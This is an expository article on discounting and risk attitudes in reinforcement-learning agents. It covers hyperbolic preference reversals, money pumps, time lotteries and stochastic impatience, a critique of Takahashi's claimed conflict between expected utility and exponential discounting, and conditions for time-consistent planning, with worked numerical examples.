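# Time inconsistency and preference cycles in artificial agents that discount the future and weigh risk

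## Discounting, risk attitudes and what counts as inconsistency

An agent is time-inconsistent if the plan it ranks highest today no longer ranks highest when the time comes to carry it out, even though the agent has learned nothing in between. It has a preference cycle if, at a single moment, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Both ideas come from the study of people. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937 that people value the future as a weighted sum, usually with smaller weights on later rewards. Robert Strotz asked in 1955 whether someone free to reconsider a plan would stick to it. In the same year Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes argued that a trader could keep taking money from a person with cyclic preferences through a series of swaps. These issues are sharper for artificial agents, because a designer has to specify how much weight the agent gives to later rewards relative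 to earlier ones, and to uncertain rewards relative to sure ones.

The usual choices are exponential discounting for delay and risk-neutral expected utility for uncertainty. That pair is the baseline for judging every other rule.

### An agent and its objective

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe the set-up that is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward, which is just a number, together with an observation. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history so far. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value:

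$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} d(t)\,r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward t steps from now, and 𝔼 is the expectation over random outcomes. The discount function d(t) gives the weight on a reward at delay t, with d(0) = 1.

Exponential discounting sets d(t) = γ^t for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the weights run 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, and each further step of delay reduces the weight by a tenth of its current value. Hyperbolic discounting sets d(t) = 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.2 the weights begin 1, 0.83, 0.71, 0.63, so the first step reduces the weight by 17 per cent, but the step from 30 to 31 reduces it by less than 3 per cent. At step 30 the exponential weight is 0.04 and the hyperbolic weight is 0.14. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, add a cruder rule, bounded planning,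 which gives full weight to everything within n steps and none to anything later. They also point out that exponential weights add up to a finite number, 1/(1 − γ), but hyperbolic weights do not, so a hyperbolic agent in an endless task may face plans of infinite value. They mostly avoid this problem by considering tasks that are sure to end.

For uncertainty the standard formula is expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms about choice between lotteries. If outcome x_i has probability p_i and utility u(x_i), then

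$$EU=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

An agent is risk-neutral if it is indifferent between a gamble and receiving the gamble's average payoff for certain at the same time. For example, a risk-neutral agent values a coin toss that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails at 50. An agent whose utility is the square root of the payoff gets an expected utility of 5 from the toss, the same as from a sure 25. This sure amount, which the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble, is called the gamble's certainty equivalent, and the agent would give up the toss for any sure amount above it. Both agents maximise expected utility. Risk aversion that comes from a curved utility function is therefore consistent with expected utility theory, and it differs from replacing the average itself with some other summary of the gamble, such as its worst part.

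When d(t) = γ^t, the formula for V combines the two standard rules. It discounts exponentially and takes a plain average of the discounted totals, which makes the agent risk-neutral about those totals.

### What a discount factor can stand for

Economists usually treat γ as a measure of impatience, and so as part of the agent's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this reading to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived a single constant discount factor from two conditions: preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates, and they favour an earlier reward over an otherwise equal later one.

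Lattimore and Hutter mention another reading that involves no impatience. Suppose the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at every step and cares about nothing after its death. Its chance of surviving to collect a reward t steps away is γ^t, so an agent that counts all rewards equally ends up with exactly the exponential weights. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives this as an identity between the discounted sum and the expected undiscounted total up to a random stopping time. At γ = 0.99, the agent has a one per cent chance of dying at each step and lives for 100 steps on average. However, a single γ cannot vary with the state or the action, so it misdescribes any task where the agent's actions affect its chance of termination.

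Often, though, γ is a convenience. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the discounted sum stays finite, and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the Bellman operator becomes a contraction. This operator updates the value of each state to the reward there plus the discounted value of the states that follow. Because it is a contraction, each update shrinks the gap between any two candidate sets of values, so repeated updates converge on one answer. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares discounting across biology, economics and machine learning, finds that the discount factor in reinforcement learning is mostly treated as a setting chosen for computational reasons. A designer who sets γ to 0.99 may therefore not be expressing a view about how the agent should value future rewards.

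Behaviour alone may not show which reading is right. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a reward that grows at an average rate g with volatility σ, and an agent with relative risk aversion η, a measure of how sharply its utility function bends. The certainty equivalent of the reward then grows at g − ησ²/2. With 5 per cent growth, 20 per cent volatility and η = 2, the penalty for risk is 4 percentage points, so the certainty equivalent grows at only 1 per cent. An agent that discounts at 2 per cent therefore takes the money at once, while a risk-neutral agent with the same discount rate waits. Someone who saw only the choices and assumed risk neutrality would attribute the difference to impatience.

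### One hundred dollars or one hundred and ten

The standard example of a preference reversal is a choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses it for a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per day, but the reversal also occurs with a milder k = 0.2. The calculation here treats dollars as utility and assumes the agent always measures delay from the current day (re-anchored discounting). On day 0 the $100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 30) = 14.3 and the $110 is worth 110/(1 + 0.2 × 31) = 15.3, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 the $100 is worth its full 100 and the $110, still a day away, is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, so the agent takes the $100.

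| Seen from | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2: $100 / $110 | Exponential, δ = 0.95: $100 / $110 | Exponential, δ = 0.90: $100 / $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 14.3 / 15.3 | 21.5 / 22.4 | 4.24 / 4.20 |
| Day 25 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 77.4 / 80.9 | 59.0 / 58.5 |
| Day 30 | 100 / 91.7 | 100 / 104.5 | 100 / 99.0 |

The hyperbolic agent changes its mind on day 25, when the two sums are worth exactly 50 each. The patient exponential agent prefers the $110 throughout, and the impatient one prefers the $100 throughout. Neither switches because the value of the $110 divided by the value of the $100 is 1.1 × δ on every day, as the days remaining before day 30 cancel out. An exponential agent therefore always waits if δ exceeds 100/110, about 0.909, and never does if δ is lower. Strotz showed that, among discount functions that an agent re-anchors at every step, only the exponential ones rule out reversals in every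 choice. A hyperbolic agent still doesn't reverse in every choice. In this one it reverses only if k is above 0.1, since at k = 0.1 the $110 is still worth exactly 100 on day 30.

The preference reversal is due more to re-anchoring than to the shape of the discount curve, as the hazard reading of discounting shows. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives hyperbolic weights for an agent that faces a constant daily risk of termination but is unsure how large the risk is. For a suitable belief about the risk, the chance of surviving t days is 1/(1 + t/β), which is the hyperbola with k = 1/β. Setting β = 5 days gives the k of the example. But thirty days of survival are evidence that the risk is small. An agent that updates its belief in the ordinary way reaches day 30 with β = 35, and values the $110 tomorrow at 106.9, so it waits as planned. The reversal appears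 only if the agent applies k = 0.2 again on day 30, ignoring the evidence from its survival.

People seem to behave like the hyperbolic agent. In *Exponential discounting anomalies*, Collins reports an experiment by Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) in which 34 of 36 subjects switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both shrank.

### Changed plans, reversals and cycles

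An agent can change its plan without being inconsistent, because it may have learned something new. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) gives an example in which a consistent agent changes its plan often and always in the same direction. Someone chooses a snack in advance. When the time comes to eat, there is an 80 per cent chance that they will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and a 20 per cent chance that they will feel gorged and prefer the healthy one by 5 units. In advance, the healthy snack has the higher expected utility, by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units. A consistent maximiser of expected utility therefore picks the healthy snack, then switches to the unhealthy one 80 per cent of the time after learning how they feel.

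The example resembles a well-known study by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), which found much the same pattern. Collins reports that about half of the 200 participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but on the day only 25 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women did. Collins takes this as evidence of time inconsistency. Strack and Taubinsky argue that the data cannot show it. Their proof covers cases where the options lie along one dimension, the agent's later preferences have a single peak, and the observer sees the full advance ranking. In these cases, observed choices rule out a time-consistent expected-utility agent only if the ranking of some pair of options flips with probability one. This is a demanding standard for any test that infers inconsistency from changed choices, whether the subjects are people or programs. The $100 and $110 case meets it only because it stipulates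 that nothing happens between day 0 and day 30 except the passing of time.

A preference reversal is a change of ranking over time with nothing new learned. A change of behaviour alone is easily mistaken for one. Tannira and Bettencourt describe an exponential discounter waiting for a reward that grows by a fixed amount each period. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, it waits until period 20 and then collects. They call this a preference reversal, but the agent is carrying out its plan. It would have named period 20 if asked at period 5 or at period 15, and its ranking of any two future dates never changes.

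How much a real reversal harms an agent depends on what the agent expects of itself. A naive agent assumes its later selves will follow its current plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. A precommitted agent, which Skalse and Abate call resolute, stays bound to the objective it had at the start. They illustrate the difference with a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. The agent can go home for a reward of 0 instead of joining or instead of exercising, and it discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The precommitted agent joins and exercises. The naive agent joins, then goes home and loses the fee. The sophisticated agent foresees this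 and never joins, so it keeps the fee but misses out on a plan it would have liked to follow through. Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting all three agents choose optimally and the distinction disappears.

An agent can have cyclic preferences at a single moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Jay, who is choosing between three jobs. Job A is very stimulating and badly paid, job B is middling on both counts, and job C is dull and very well paid. Jay prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the gap in pay looks too small to justify the duller work. But he prefers C to A, because the gap in pay between them is large. Jay's preferences may never change, and he still has no best option. By contrast, the hyperbolic agent in the $100 and $110 example ranks its options without a cycle on any given day.

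An agent with cyclic preferences is the classic target of a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable when each is offered but that leave it surely worse off. In the simplest version, the agent trades around the cycle and pays a small fee to get back what it owned at the start. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, so money pumps are relevant to risk attitudes as well as to cycles. It is less obvious whether they are also relevant to reversals over time, since the agent holds one preference on day 0 and the conflicting one on day 30, never both at once.

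Two questions remain open. The first is whether the standard rules, expected utility and exponential discounting, are themselves sound. *A Note on the Relationship of Normative Principles Between Decision Under Risk* (2025) argues that they are incompatible. If that were right, an agent that follows both would face a conflict even without any modification. The second question is which departures from those rules do harm, by making the agent abandon its own plans or pay for trades that leave it with less than it had.

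## Whether expected utility and exponential discounting contradict each other

Taiki Takahashi claims in *A Note on the Relationship of Normative Principles Between Decision Under Risk* that the two standard rules contradict each other. He builds on a proposal by Howard Rachlin and colleagues (1986, 1991) that people and animals treat an uncertain reward as a delayed one. Someone who replays a game until they win will wait longer, on average, if the chance of winning each time is lower.

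### From odds to waiting times

Suppose the first trial happens immediately, each trial takes no time, and one unit of time passes between trials. A gamble with probability p of winning takes 1/p trials on average to win, so the average wait is 1/p − 1 units of time. This equals (1 − p)/p, the odds against winning, O. If p = 0.25, the average wait is three units.

Takahashi then compares two formulas from psychology for how the value of a reward with utility u falls as the odds against it, O, rise. One is exponential, u·e^(−kO), and the other is hyperbolic, u/(1 + kO). If the odds against winning really are a waiting time, economists count the exponential formula as rational, and the hyperbolic formula leads to preference reversals. Expected utility theory values a gamble with probability p of winning at p·u. Since 1 + O = 1/p, this equals u/(1 + O), the hyperbolic formula with k = 1. Takahashi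 concludes that expected utility theory violates exponential discounting, the norm for choice over time, and that nobody can consistently follow both.

The algebra is correct. The weak point is Rachlin's equation of probability with delay, and Takahashi acknowledges that the argument depends entirely on it. He defends it with his earlier experiment, in which people's choices about one-off gambles fitted a generalised version of Rachlin's model. That experiment is evidence of how people perceive probabilities, not of how a consistent agent should treat them. The psychological evidence is also mixed. Takahashi cites findings that people discount small rewards steeply for delay but only weakly for risk, and that problem gamblers discount delayed rewards more than other people do, though they are thought to discount risky rewards less. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that risk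 and delay are the same thing.

The premise also requires that trials take no time, an assumption the psychologist Peter Killeen has questioned. If each trial lasts as long as the gap between trials, the average wait at p = 0.25 is seven units instead of three. Even a sure win then takes one unit, although the odds against it are zero.

### What an exponential discounter pays for a repeated gamble

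Suppose that the agent really can repeat the gamble until it wins. Let N be the number of losing trials before the first win. The chance that N = n is (1 − p)^n·p, and a prize that arrives after n intervals has weight δ^n. An exponential discounter that maximises expected utility averages these weights:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^N]=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}p(1-p)^n\delta^n=\frac{p}{1-\delta(1-p)}=\frac{1}{1+(1-\delta)O}$$

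Dividing the numerator and denominator by p in the last step gives a hyperbola in O with k = 1 − δ. The agent discounts every delay exponentially, but averaging those exponential weights over a random wait produces the hyperbolic shape.

With p = 0.25 and δ = 0.9 the prize is worth 1/1.3 = 0.769 of its full utility. The formula that Takahashi treats as the rational one discounts the average wait of three intervals instead, which gives 0.9³ = 0.729. The two calculations drift further apart as the agent becomes less patient:

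| δ per interval | Average of the discounted values, p = 0.25 | Discounted value of the average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.769 | 0.729 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

The last row gives the expected utility result. An agent with δ = 0 cares only about immediate rewards, so it counts only the first trial and values the prize at p. A one-off gamble is worth p to an agent with any δ, because there is no second trial to wait for. Takahashi's k = 1 therefore corresponds to a one-off gamble on Rachlin's scale, and we can't infer from it how the agent discounts time.

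The hyperbola in O doesn't make the agent revise a plan either. The hyperbolic agent in the $100 and $110 example changed its mind because the delays shrank, but the odds against winning stay constant. After ten losses at p = 0.25 they are still three to one, and the prize is still worth 0.769 at the start of the next trial. Suppose the agent must choose on day 30 between starting the series of trials for a prize of 100 and taking a sure 75. On day 0, the series is worth 3.26 and the sure payment 3.18. On day 30, they are worth 76.9 and 75. The ratio between them is the same on every day in between, so the agent starts the series as planned.

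Another reason to doubt that odds are the right scale is that they don't add the way delays do. Exponential discounting is consistent because weights multiply when delays add, so waiting two steps and then three has the same weight as waiting five. Probabilities also multiply, so an agent that must win two coin tosses has a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the odds against winning are one to one for each toss and three to one for both, whereas adding them would give two to one. The quantity that adds is −ln p. Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability p, which is exactly exponential in −ln p.

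An agent that discounts a prize exponentially in the odds against winning it can assign two values to the same gamble. With a factor of 0.9, it values a prize that requires winning one fair coin toss at 0.9 of the prize. If the prize requires winning two tosses, the agent values it at 0.81 when it works through the tosses one at a time and at 0.729 when it treats them as a single gamble. A trader could exploit this inconsistency. Expected utility gives 0.25 by both methods.

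### Axioms that yield both rules together

If the rules contradicted each other, no set of conditions could lead to both. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2026), in *Discounted Subjective Expected Utility in Continuous Time*, give six conditions that together hold exactly when an agent ranks its options by

$$V(f)=\int_S\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,u\big(f(s,t)\big)\,dt\,d\mu(s)$$

An option f assigns an outcome to every state of the world s and time t. The agent has a discount rate λ, a bounded utility function u, and subjective probabilities μ over states. Because the integrals over time and states can be swapped, the agent gets the same value for f whether it discounts each possible stream and then averages over states, or averages over states at each moment and then discounts.

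Two of the six conditions matter most. Stationarity requires the agent to rank two options the same way if both start later and it receives the same thing in the meantime. Dominance requires the agent to prefer one option to another if the first gives it a better stream in every state. The other four conditions cover continuity, measurability and the ranking of streams without uncertainty.

Bastianello and Vergopoulos, like Rachlin, connect probability with time, but they don't treat a gamble as a wait. Suppose a bet pays $10 a year forever if event E occurs. The agent names the date t_E that would make it indifferent between the bet and a sure $10 a year until t_E. Its probability for E is then 1 − e^(−λt_E), where λ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a probability of one half corresponds to 13.9 years of sure income, and a probability of one quarter to 5.8 years.

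Bastianello and Vergopoulos show why stationarity and dominance guarantee that numbers obtained in this way behave like probabilities. If two events can't both happen, the probability that either happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. In the simplest case, E and F are complementary events and the agent is indifferent between betting on E and betting on F. Let t be the date that splits an endless income stream into two parts of equal present value.

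Suppose exactly one of E and F will occur, and an agent is indifferent between a bet that pays $10 forever if E occurs and one that pays $10 forever if F occurs. Suppose also that the payments before some time t are worth as much to it as the payments from t onwards. The agent starts with the bet on E. By stationarity, it is indifferent to switching the payments from t onwards to F, so that it gets $10 until t if E occurs and $10 from t onwards if F occurs. By dominance, it is also indifferent to moving the payments under F to the period before t, because the two halves have equal value. It then gets $10 until t whichever event occurs. The bet on E is therefore worth half as much as a sure $10 forever, so E has probability one half.

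The same two conditions imply the independence axiom of expected utility, which requires the ranking of two gambles to stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Stationarity also forces discounting to be exponential, so in this framework the two standard rules rest on shared assumptions. Those assumptions are demanding. Bastianello and Vergopoulos point out that stationarity excludes other plausible ways of discounting and, together with dominance, any aversion to bets with unknown odds. Their theorem also covers only choices made at time 0, and they say they don't yet know which conditions would give the same result for an agent that keeps choosing at later dates.

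### A taste for uncertain dates

An agent that follows both rules will, oddly, prefer a time lottery, which pays a fixed prize at a random date, to the same prize delivered for certain at the average date. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the prize arrives at step 1 or step 9 with equal chances. The lottery is worth (0.9 + 0.9⁹)/2 = 0.644 of the prize, while certain delivery at step 5 is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590. The agent would give up as much as 8 per cent of the prize to have the random date, because moving the prize from step 5 to step 1 adds 0.310 to its value, while moving it to step 9 takes away only 0.203.

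The repeated gamble is also a time lottery, with an average wait of three intervals. The agent values it at 0.769, compared with 0.729 for a sure win after three intervals, and the difference is the extra value it places on not knowing when it will win. The size of this effect depends on how the spread of dates compares with the agent's horizon. At δ = 0.99, with possible dates of 1 and 9, the random date is worth 0.952 and the sure one 0.951. With dates of 10 and 90, the values are 0.655 and 0.605.

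Hyperbolic discounting also favors the random date. At k = 0.2, the lottery over steps 1 and 9 is worth 0.595 and the sure date is worth 0.500. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, call an agent that always prefers the random date risk-seeking over time lotteries. In the *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"*, they prove that an agent that takes the expectation of discounted utility is risk-seeking over time lotteries exactly when its discount function is convex, meaning that the function falls by less at each step.

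Such an agent also cannot be risk-averse about dates throughout an endless future, because its discount function would have to fall by at least as much at every step as at the step before. If the weight fell from 1 to 0.9 in the first step, it would reach zero within ten steps and then go negative. The agent can prefer a sure date to a small spread around it at some points in time, but only finitely many.

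Expected utility and exponential discounting are still consistent with each other here. The agent has one ranking and follows it, so when it gives something up for a random date, it gets the outcome it prefers. A designer may not want an agent that prefers random dates, because a delivery or repair at an unpredictable time can cause losses that the discount factor doesn't capture. Any such losses belong in the reward.

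Most people don't consistently prefer random delays. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) reports figures from an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues in which each subject made five choices between time lotteries. With delays of up to 12 weeks, 2.9 per cent of subjects were always risk-seeking, 12.4 per cent were always risk-averse, and 84.7 per cent were sometimes each. With delays of up to five weeks, the mixed group was 86.8 per cent. Expected utility with exponential discounting predicts that every subject would always be risk-seeking. Animals come much closer to this prediction. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021) cites surveys of foraging studies that found that animals of many species consistently prefer random delays.

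### Why the taste is hard to remove

A designer could try to make an agent dislike uncertain dates by adding a penalty for spread in the dates. DeJarnette and colleagues found that an agent with such a penalty tends to violate stochastic impatience, which is the preference for pairing the larger prize with the earlier date. Suppose a coin decides whether the agent gets $100 or $20. Under arrangement A, the $100 would arrive at step 1 and the $20 at step 9. Under arrangement B, the $20 would arrive at step 1 and the $100 at step 9. An agent with stochastic impatience prefers A. The exponential agent with δ = 0.9 and dollars as utility does, since A is worth 48.9 and B only 28.4. So does any agent that maximises expected discounted utility and gives later rewards less weight.

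*Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* establishes that in a very broad class of models, including many that depart from expected utility or from exponential discounting, an agent that prefers the sure date even once must also violate stochastic impatience somewhere. The reason is easiest to see for an agent that keeps expected utility and discounts sure rewards exponentially, but scores each discounted reward through some increasing function φ before averaging:

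$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi\big(\delta^t u(x)\big)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[g\big(\ln u(x)-rt\big)\right],\qquad r=-\ln\delta$$

Here g(z) stands for φ(e^z), and the size and date of the prize enter only through z = ln u(x) − rt. A time lottery spreads z out around its average, and the agent dislikes every such lottery only if g is concave. Arrangement A spreads z out more than B does, because it combines the best prize with the best date and the worst prize with the worst date. The average of z is the same in A and B, so the agent always prefers A only if g is convex. An agent with both preferences would therefore need a g that is both concave and convex, which is a straight line, but an agent with a straight g is indifferent in both cases.

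The function φ(y) = −1/y penalises low discounted values heavily. With it, the lottery over steps 1 and 9 is as good as a certain discounted value of 0.542. This is less than the sure date's 0.590, so the agent is risk-averse about dates, as intended. But it now values A at 14.3 and B at 24.6. It prefers B, in which the $100 would come late and the $20 early, because B avoids the outcome in which the small prize also comes late.

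### What has to give

DeJarnette and colleagues offer two ways to model people who dislike uncertain dates. The first drops stochastic impatience and uses the formula with φ. The second keeps stochastic impatience and applies the independence axiom within each period but not across periods.

Larry Selden's 1978 model shows how the second option can work. The agent replaces the uncertain payment at each date with its certainty equivalent, then discounts these amounts and adds them up. If the agent uses a square-root utility for risk, an even chance of $100 is worth $25. A $100 prize that arrives at either step 1 or step 9 gives an even chance of $100 at each date, so with δ = 0.9 it is worth 22.5 + 9.7 = 32.2, compared with 59.0 for the prize at the sure date. The agent avoids the random date, yet it still ranks A above B, at 24.4 to 14.2.

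The drawback is that this approach evaluates each date in isolation. It can't distinguish a prize that is certain to arrive once, on one of two equally likely dates, from two separate coin tosses that might deliver it twice or never. For many tasks, that is a worse fault than preferring random dates.

Economists have often dropped stochastic impatience without meaning to. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, study models that macroeconomists use to set risk aversion separately from the wish to smooth consumption over time. In the best known of these, by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, α measures risk aversion and 1/ψ measures the wish to smooth consumption. The two are equal under ordinary expected discounted utility. Stochastic impatience holds only if α lies between 1/ψ and 1, including 1/ψ but excluding 1.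 Estimates that fit financial data typically put α near 10 and ψ above 1, far outside this range.

A choice between two gambles illustrates this. The first gives equal chances of a permanent 20 per cent rise in consumption starting today or a permanent 10 per cent rise starting next year. The second swaps the dates, so the 20 per cent rise would start next year and the 10 per cent rise today. With the parameters of several well-known papers, the model implies a preference for the second gamble.

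Pan (2022), in *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries*, finds that the conflict depends on a further assumption, which DeJarnette and colleagues call no future bias. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. No future bias means that delaying both rewards by the same amount never makes the agent prefer the smaller, sooner one. Exponential discounters stay indifferent and hyperbolic discounters come to favour the larger reward, so both satisfy the condition. Pan proves that stochastic impatience and no future bias together make an agent risk-seeking over small spreads of dates, even under a very weak form of the independence axiom. But an agent with future bias can maximise expected utility, satisfy stochastic impatience and be risk-averse about dates.

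Pan replaces the exponential δ^t in the formula above with a general discount function D(t), so the agent maximises the expectation of φ(D(t)v(x)), where v(x) is the value of the prize. Stochastic impatience requires φ(e^z) to be convex in z, as before. Risk aversion about dates requires φ(D(t)v(x)) to be concave in t for every prize. With exponential discounting, both conditions hold only if φ(e^z) is linear in z. If the discount rate rises with delay, which is called future bias, other shapes are possible because D(t) then contributes to the concavity in t. Future bias usually isn't enough on its own, and φ must also have the right curvature.

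One of Pan's examples scores an outcome as −[−ln(D(t)v(x))]^b with D(t) = d^(t^a). Setting d = 0.99, a = 2 and b = 0.75 satisfies the conditions. For a prize with v = 0.5, receiving it at step 5 for sure scores −0.96 and a 50–50 lottery between steps 1 and 9 scores −1.06, so the agent prefers the sure date. If a coin decides between prizes with v = 0.5 and v = 0.1, giving the larger prize at step 1 and the smaller at step 9 scores −1.56, while the reverse scores −1.62, so the agent also prefers to pair the larger prize with the earlier date.

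The agent loses its ability to keep to a plan. Suppose it measures delay afresh each day, and v is proportional to the sum of money. On day 0 it compares $100 on day 30 with $110 on day 31. The weight on day 31 is only 0.54 of the weight on day 30, so the extra $10 isn't worth the wait and the agent plans to take the $100. On day 30 the weight on the next day is 0.99, so the $110 is worth 108.9 and the agent waits. The hyperbolic agent reverses in the opposite direction. Pan's solution therefore keeps expected utility and gives up exponential discounting, and a re-anchored agent changes its plans as a result. The solution may still describe people correctly, since Pan cites several experiments that found future bias, along with others that found the usual hyperbolic pattern.

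### Exponential on sure dates, something else on random ones

There is another possibility, which is to keep exponential discounting for rewards with known dates and change only how the agent handles random ones. Mu and colleagues work out everything that this allows. They consider agents that choose between fixed prizes with random dates, prefer more money and earlier dates, and satisfy a strong stationarity condition: the ranking of two such prospects doesn't change if both are postponed by the same random delay, as long as the delay is independent of the original dates. They derive this condition from the demand that an agent's preferences not depend on the calendar and that it carry out its plans, including after it learns how long the delay will be. Every such agent has a value function of the form

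$$V(x,T)=u(x)\,e^{-r\Phi(T)},\qquad \Phi(T)=\int K_a(T)\,d\mu(a),\qquad K_a(T)=\frac{1}{a}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{aT}\right]$$

Φ(T) is the sure date that the agent finds as good as the random date T. It is a weighted average of the K_a, with weights given by μ. K_0 is the ordinary average of the dates in the lottery, while K_a emphasises early dates if a is negative and late dates if a is positive. Expected utility with exponential discounting puts all the weight on a = −r.

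Consider three agents with δ = 0.9, so that r = 0.105, which put all their weight on a = −r, a = 0 and a = r respectively. They agree about every prize with a known date. For the prize at step 1 or step 9, the standard agent finds the lottery as good as a sure date of 4.18, the agent with a = 0 as good as 5, and the agent with a = r as good as 5.82. The last agent is risk-averse about dates, and it values the lottery at 0.542 of the prize, the same figure that φ(y) = −1/y gave. An independent delay multiplies the value of each of its options by the same factor, so the delay never changes its choice. The middle agent discounts the average wait. That is Takahashi's "rational" formula, which therefore describes a perfectly coherent attitude to random dates, though exponential discounting alone doesn't require it. (The theorem assumes that the wait has an upper limit, which an endless run of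 trials doesn't have.)

An agent can also mix these attitudes, as most of the human subjects did. In an example from Mu and colleagues, someone prefers a certain reward in 1 day to a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of getting it now and a 1 per cent chance of waiting 100 days. The same person prefers a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of getting it now and a 99 per cent chance of waiting 100 days to a certain wait of 99 days. In each choice, the two options have the same average delay, so no agent that is always risk-averse or always risk-seeking would have both of these strict preferences. Putting half the weight on a = 1 and half on a = −1, with time in days, produces the pattern. The first gamble is then equivalent to a certain wait of 47.7 days and the second to one of 52.3 days.

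A mixture of this kind violates the independence axiom, so the agent no longer maximises expected utility over dates. The guarantee that the agent won't change its plans covers news about an independent delay, but not news about the lottery itself. The framework also holds each prize fixed, which excludes the choice between arrangements A and B. It avoids the clash with stochastic impatience by excluding the lotteries that produce it.

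Berman and Kirstein give a reason why an agent might care only about the average wait. Suppose it faces the same time lottery repeatedly, and each round starts when the last one pays out. A $100 prize that takes 1 or 9 steps takes 5 on average, so the agent earns $20 per step in the long run, as it would with a fixed wait of 5. Averaging the two possible rates, $100 and $11.10 per step, gives $55.60, which is not what the agent earns over time. An agent that maximises long-run growth is therefore indifferent between random and fixed dates with the same average wait.

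Berman and Kirstein argue that this fits the human data better than the standard theory does. In the experiments, people showed no clear preference when the two ways of averaging gave similar rates. But they moved towards the safer option when the rates were further apart, which neutrality doesn't predict either. The argument also assumes that the lottery is repeated, so it hardly applies to an agent that faces a time lottery once.

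The two standard rules do conflict in one setting, when agents that each follow both rules have to choose as a group. Suppose one member discounts at δ = 0.9 and another at δ = 0.5, and the group averages their discount weights. The group's weights at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps are 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43. The ratio of each weight to the previous one rises from 0.70 to 0.76 to 0.81, so the group discounts like a hyperbolic agent and is open to the same preference reversals.

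Mu and colleagues prove that this result holds beyond the example. If members share a utility function, a group that follows both expected utility and exponential discounting and respects every unanimous preference among them must adopt the preferences of a single member. A group that gives up expected utility over dates can instead evaluate each lottery by averaging the sure dates that its members find equally good. With equal weights, the group in the example discounts known delays at a constant factor of 0.83 per step and treats the prize at step 1 or step 9 as equivalent to a sure prize at step 3.1.

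## Which discount functions make an agent change its plan

A discount function makes an agent change its plan if the passing of time alone alters how much one future date counts relative to another. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) distinguished between valuing a date for what falls on it and valuing it for how close it is. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or he may value it more as the day gets closer. The birthday adds the same weight to that date in January as in August, so it gives him no reason to change his plan. Closeness changes every day, and unless the discount function has a special shape, it raises the weight of near and far dates by different proportions.

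Strotz imagined a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over a period and keeps reconsidering how to divide what is left. Each new plan matches the old one only if the weight on future satisfaction falls at a constant proportional rate, which is exponential discounting, and he called this the harmony case. The relative weight of any two future dates then stays the same as they approach, as it did for the exponential agents choosing between $100 and $110.

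### The condition for keeping a plan

Strotz assumed that the agent uses the same discount function every day and measures delay afresh from the present. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption and let the agent have a different set of weights at every age. Write d^k_t for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Their theorem states that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant α_k such that

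$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^0_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

In other words, the later weights must be a constant multiple of the original weights on all the steps that remain.

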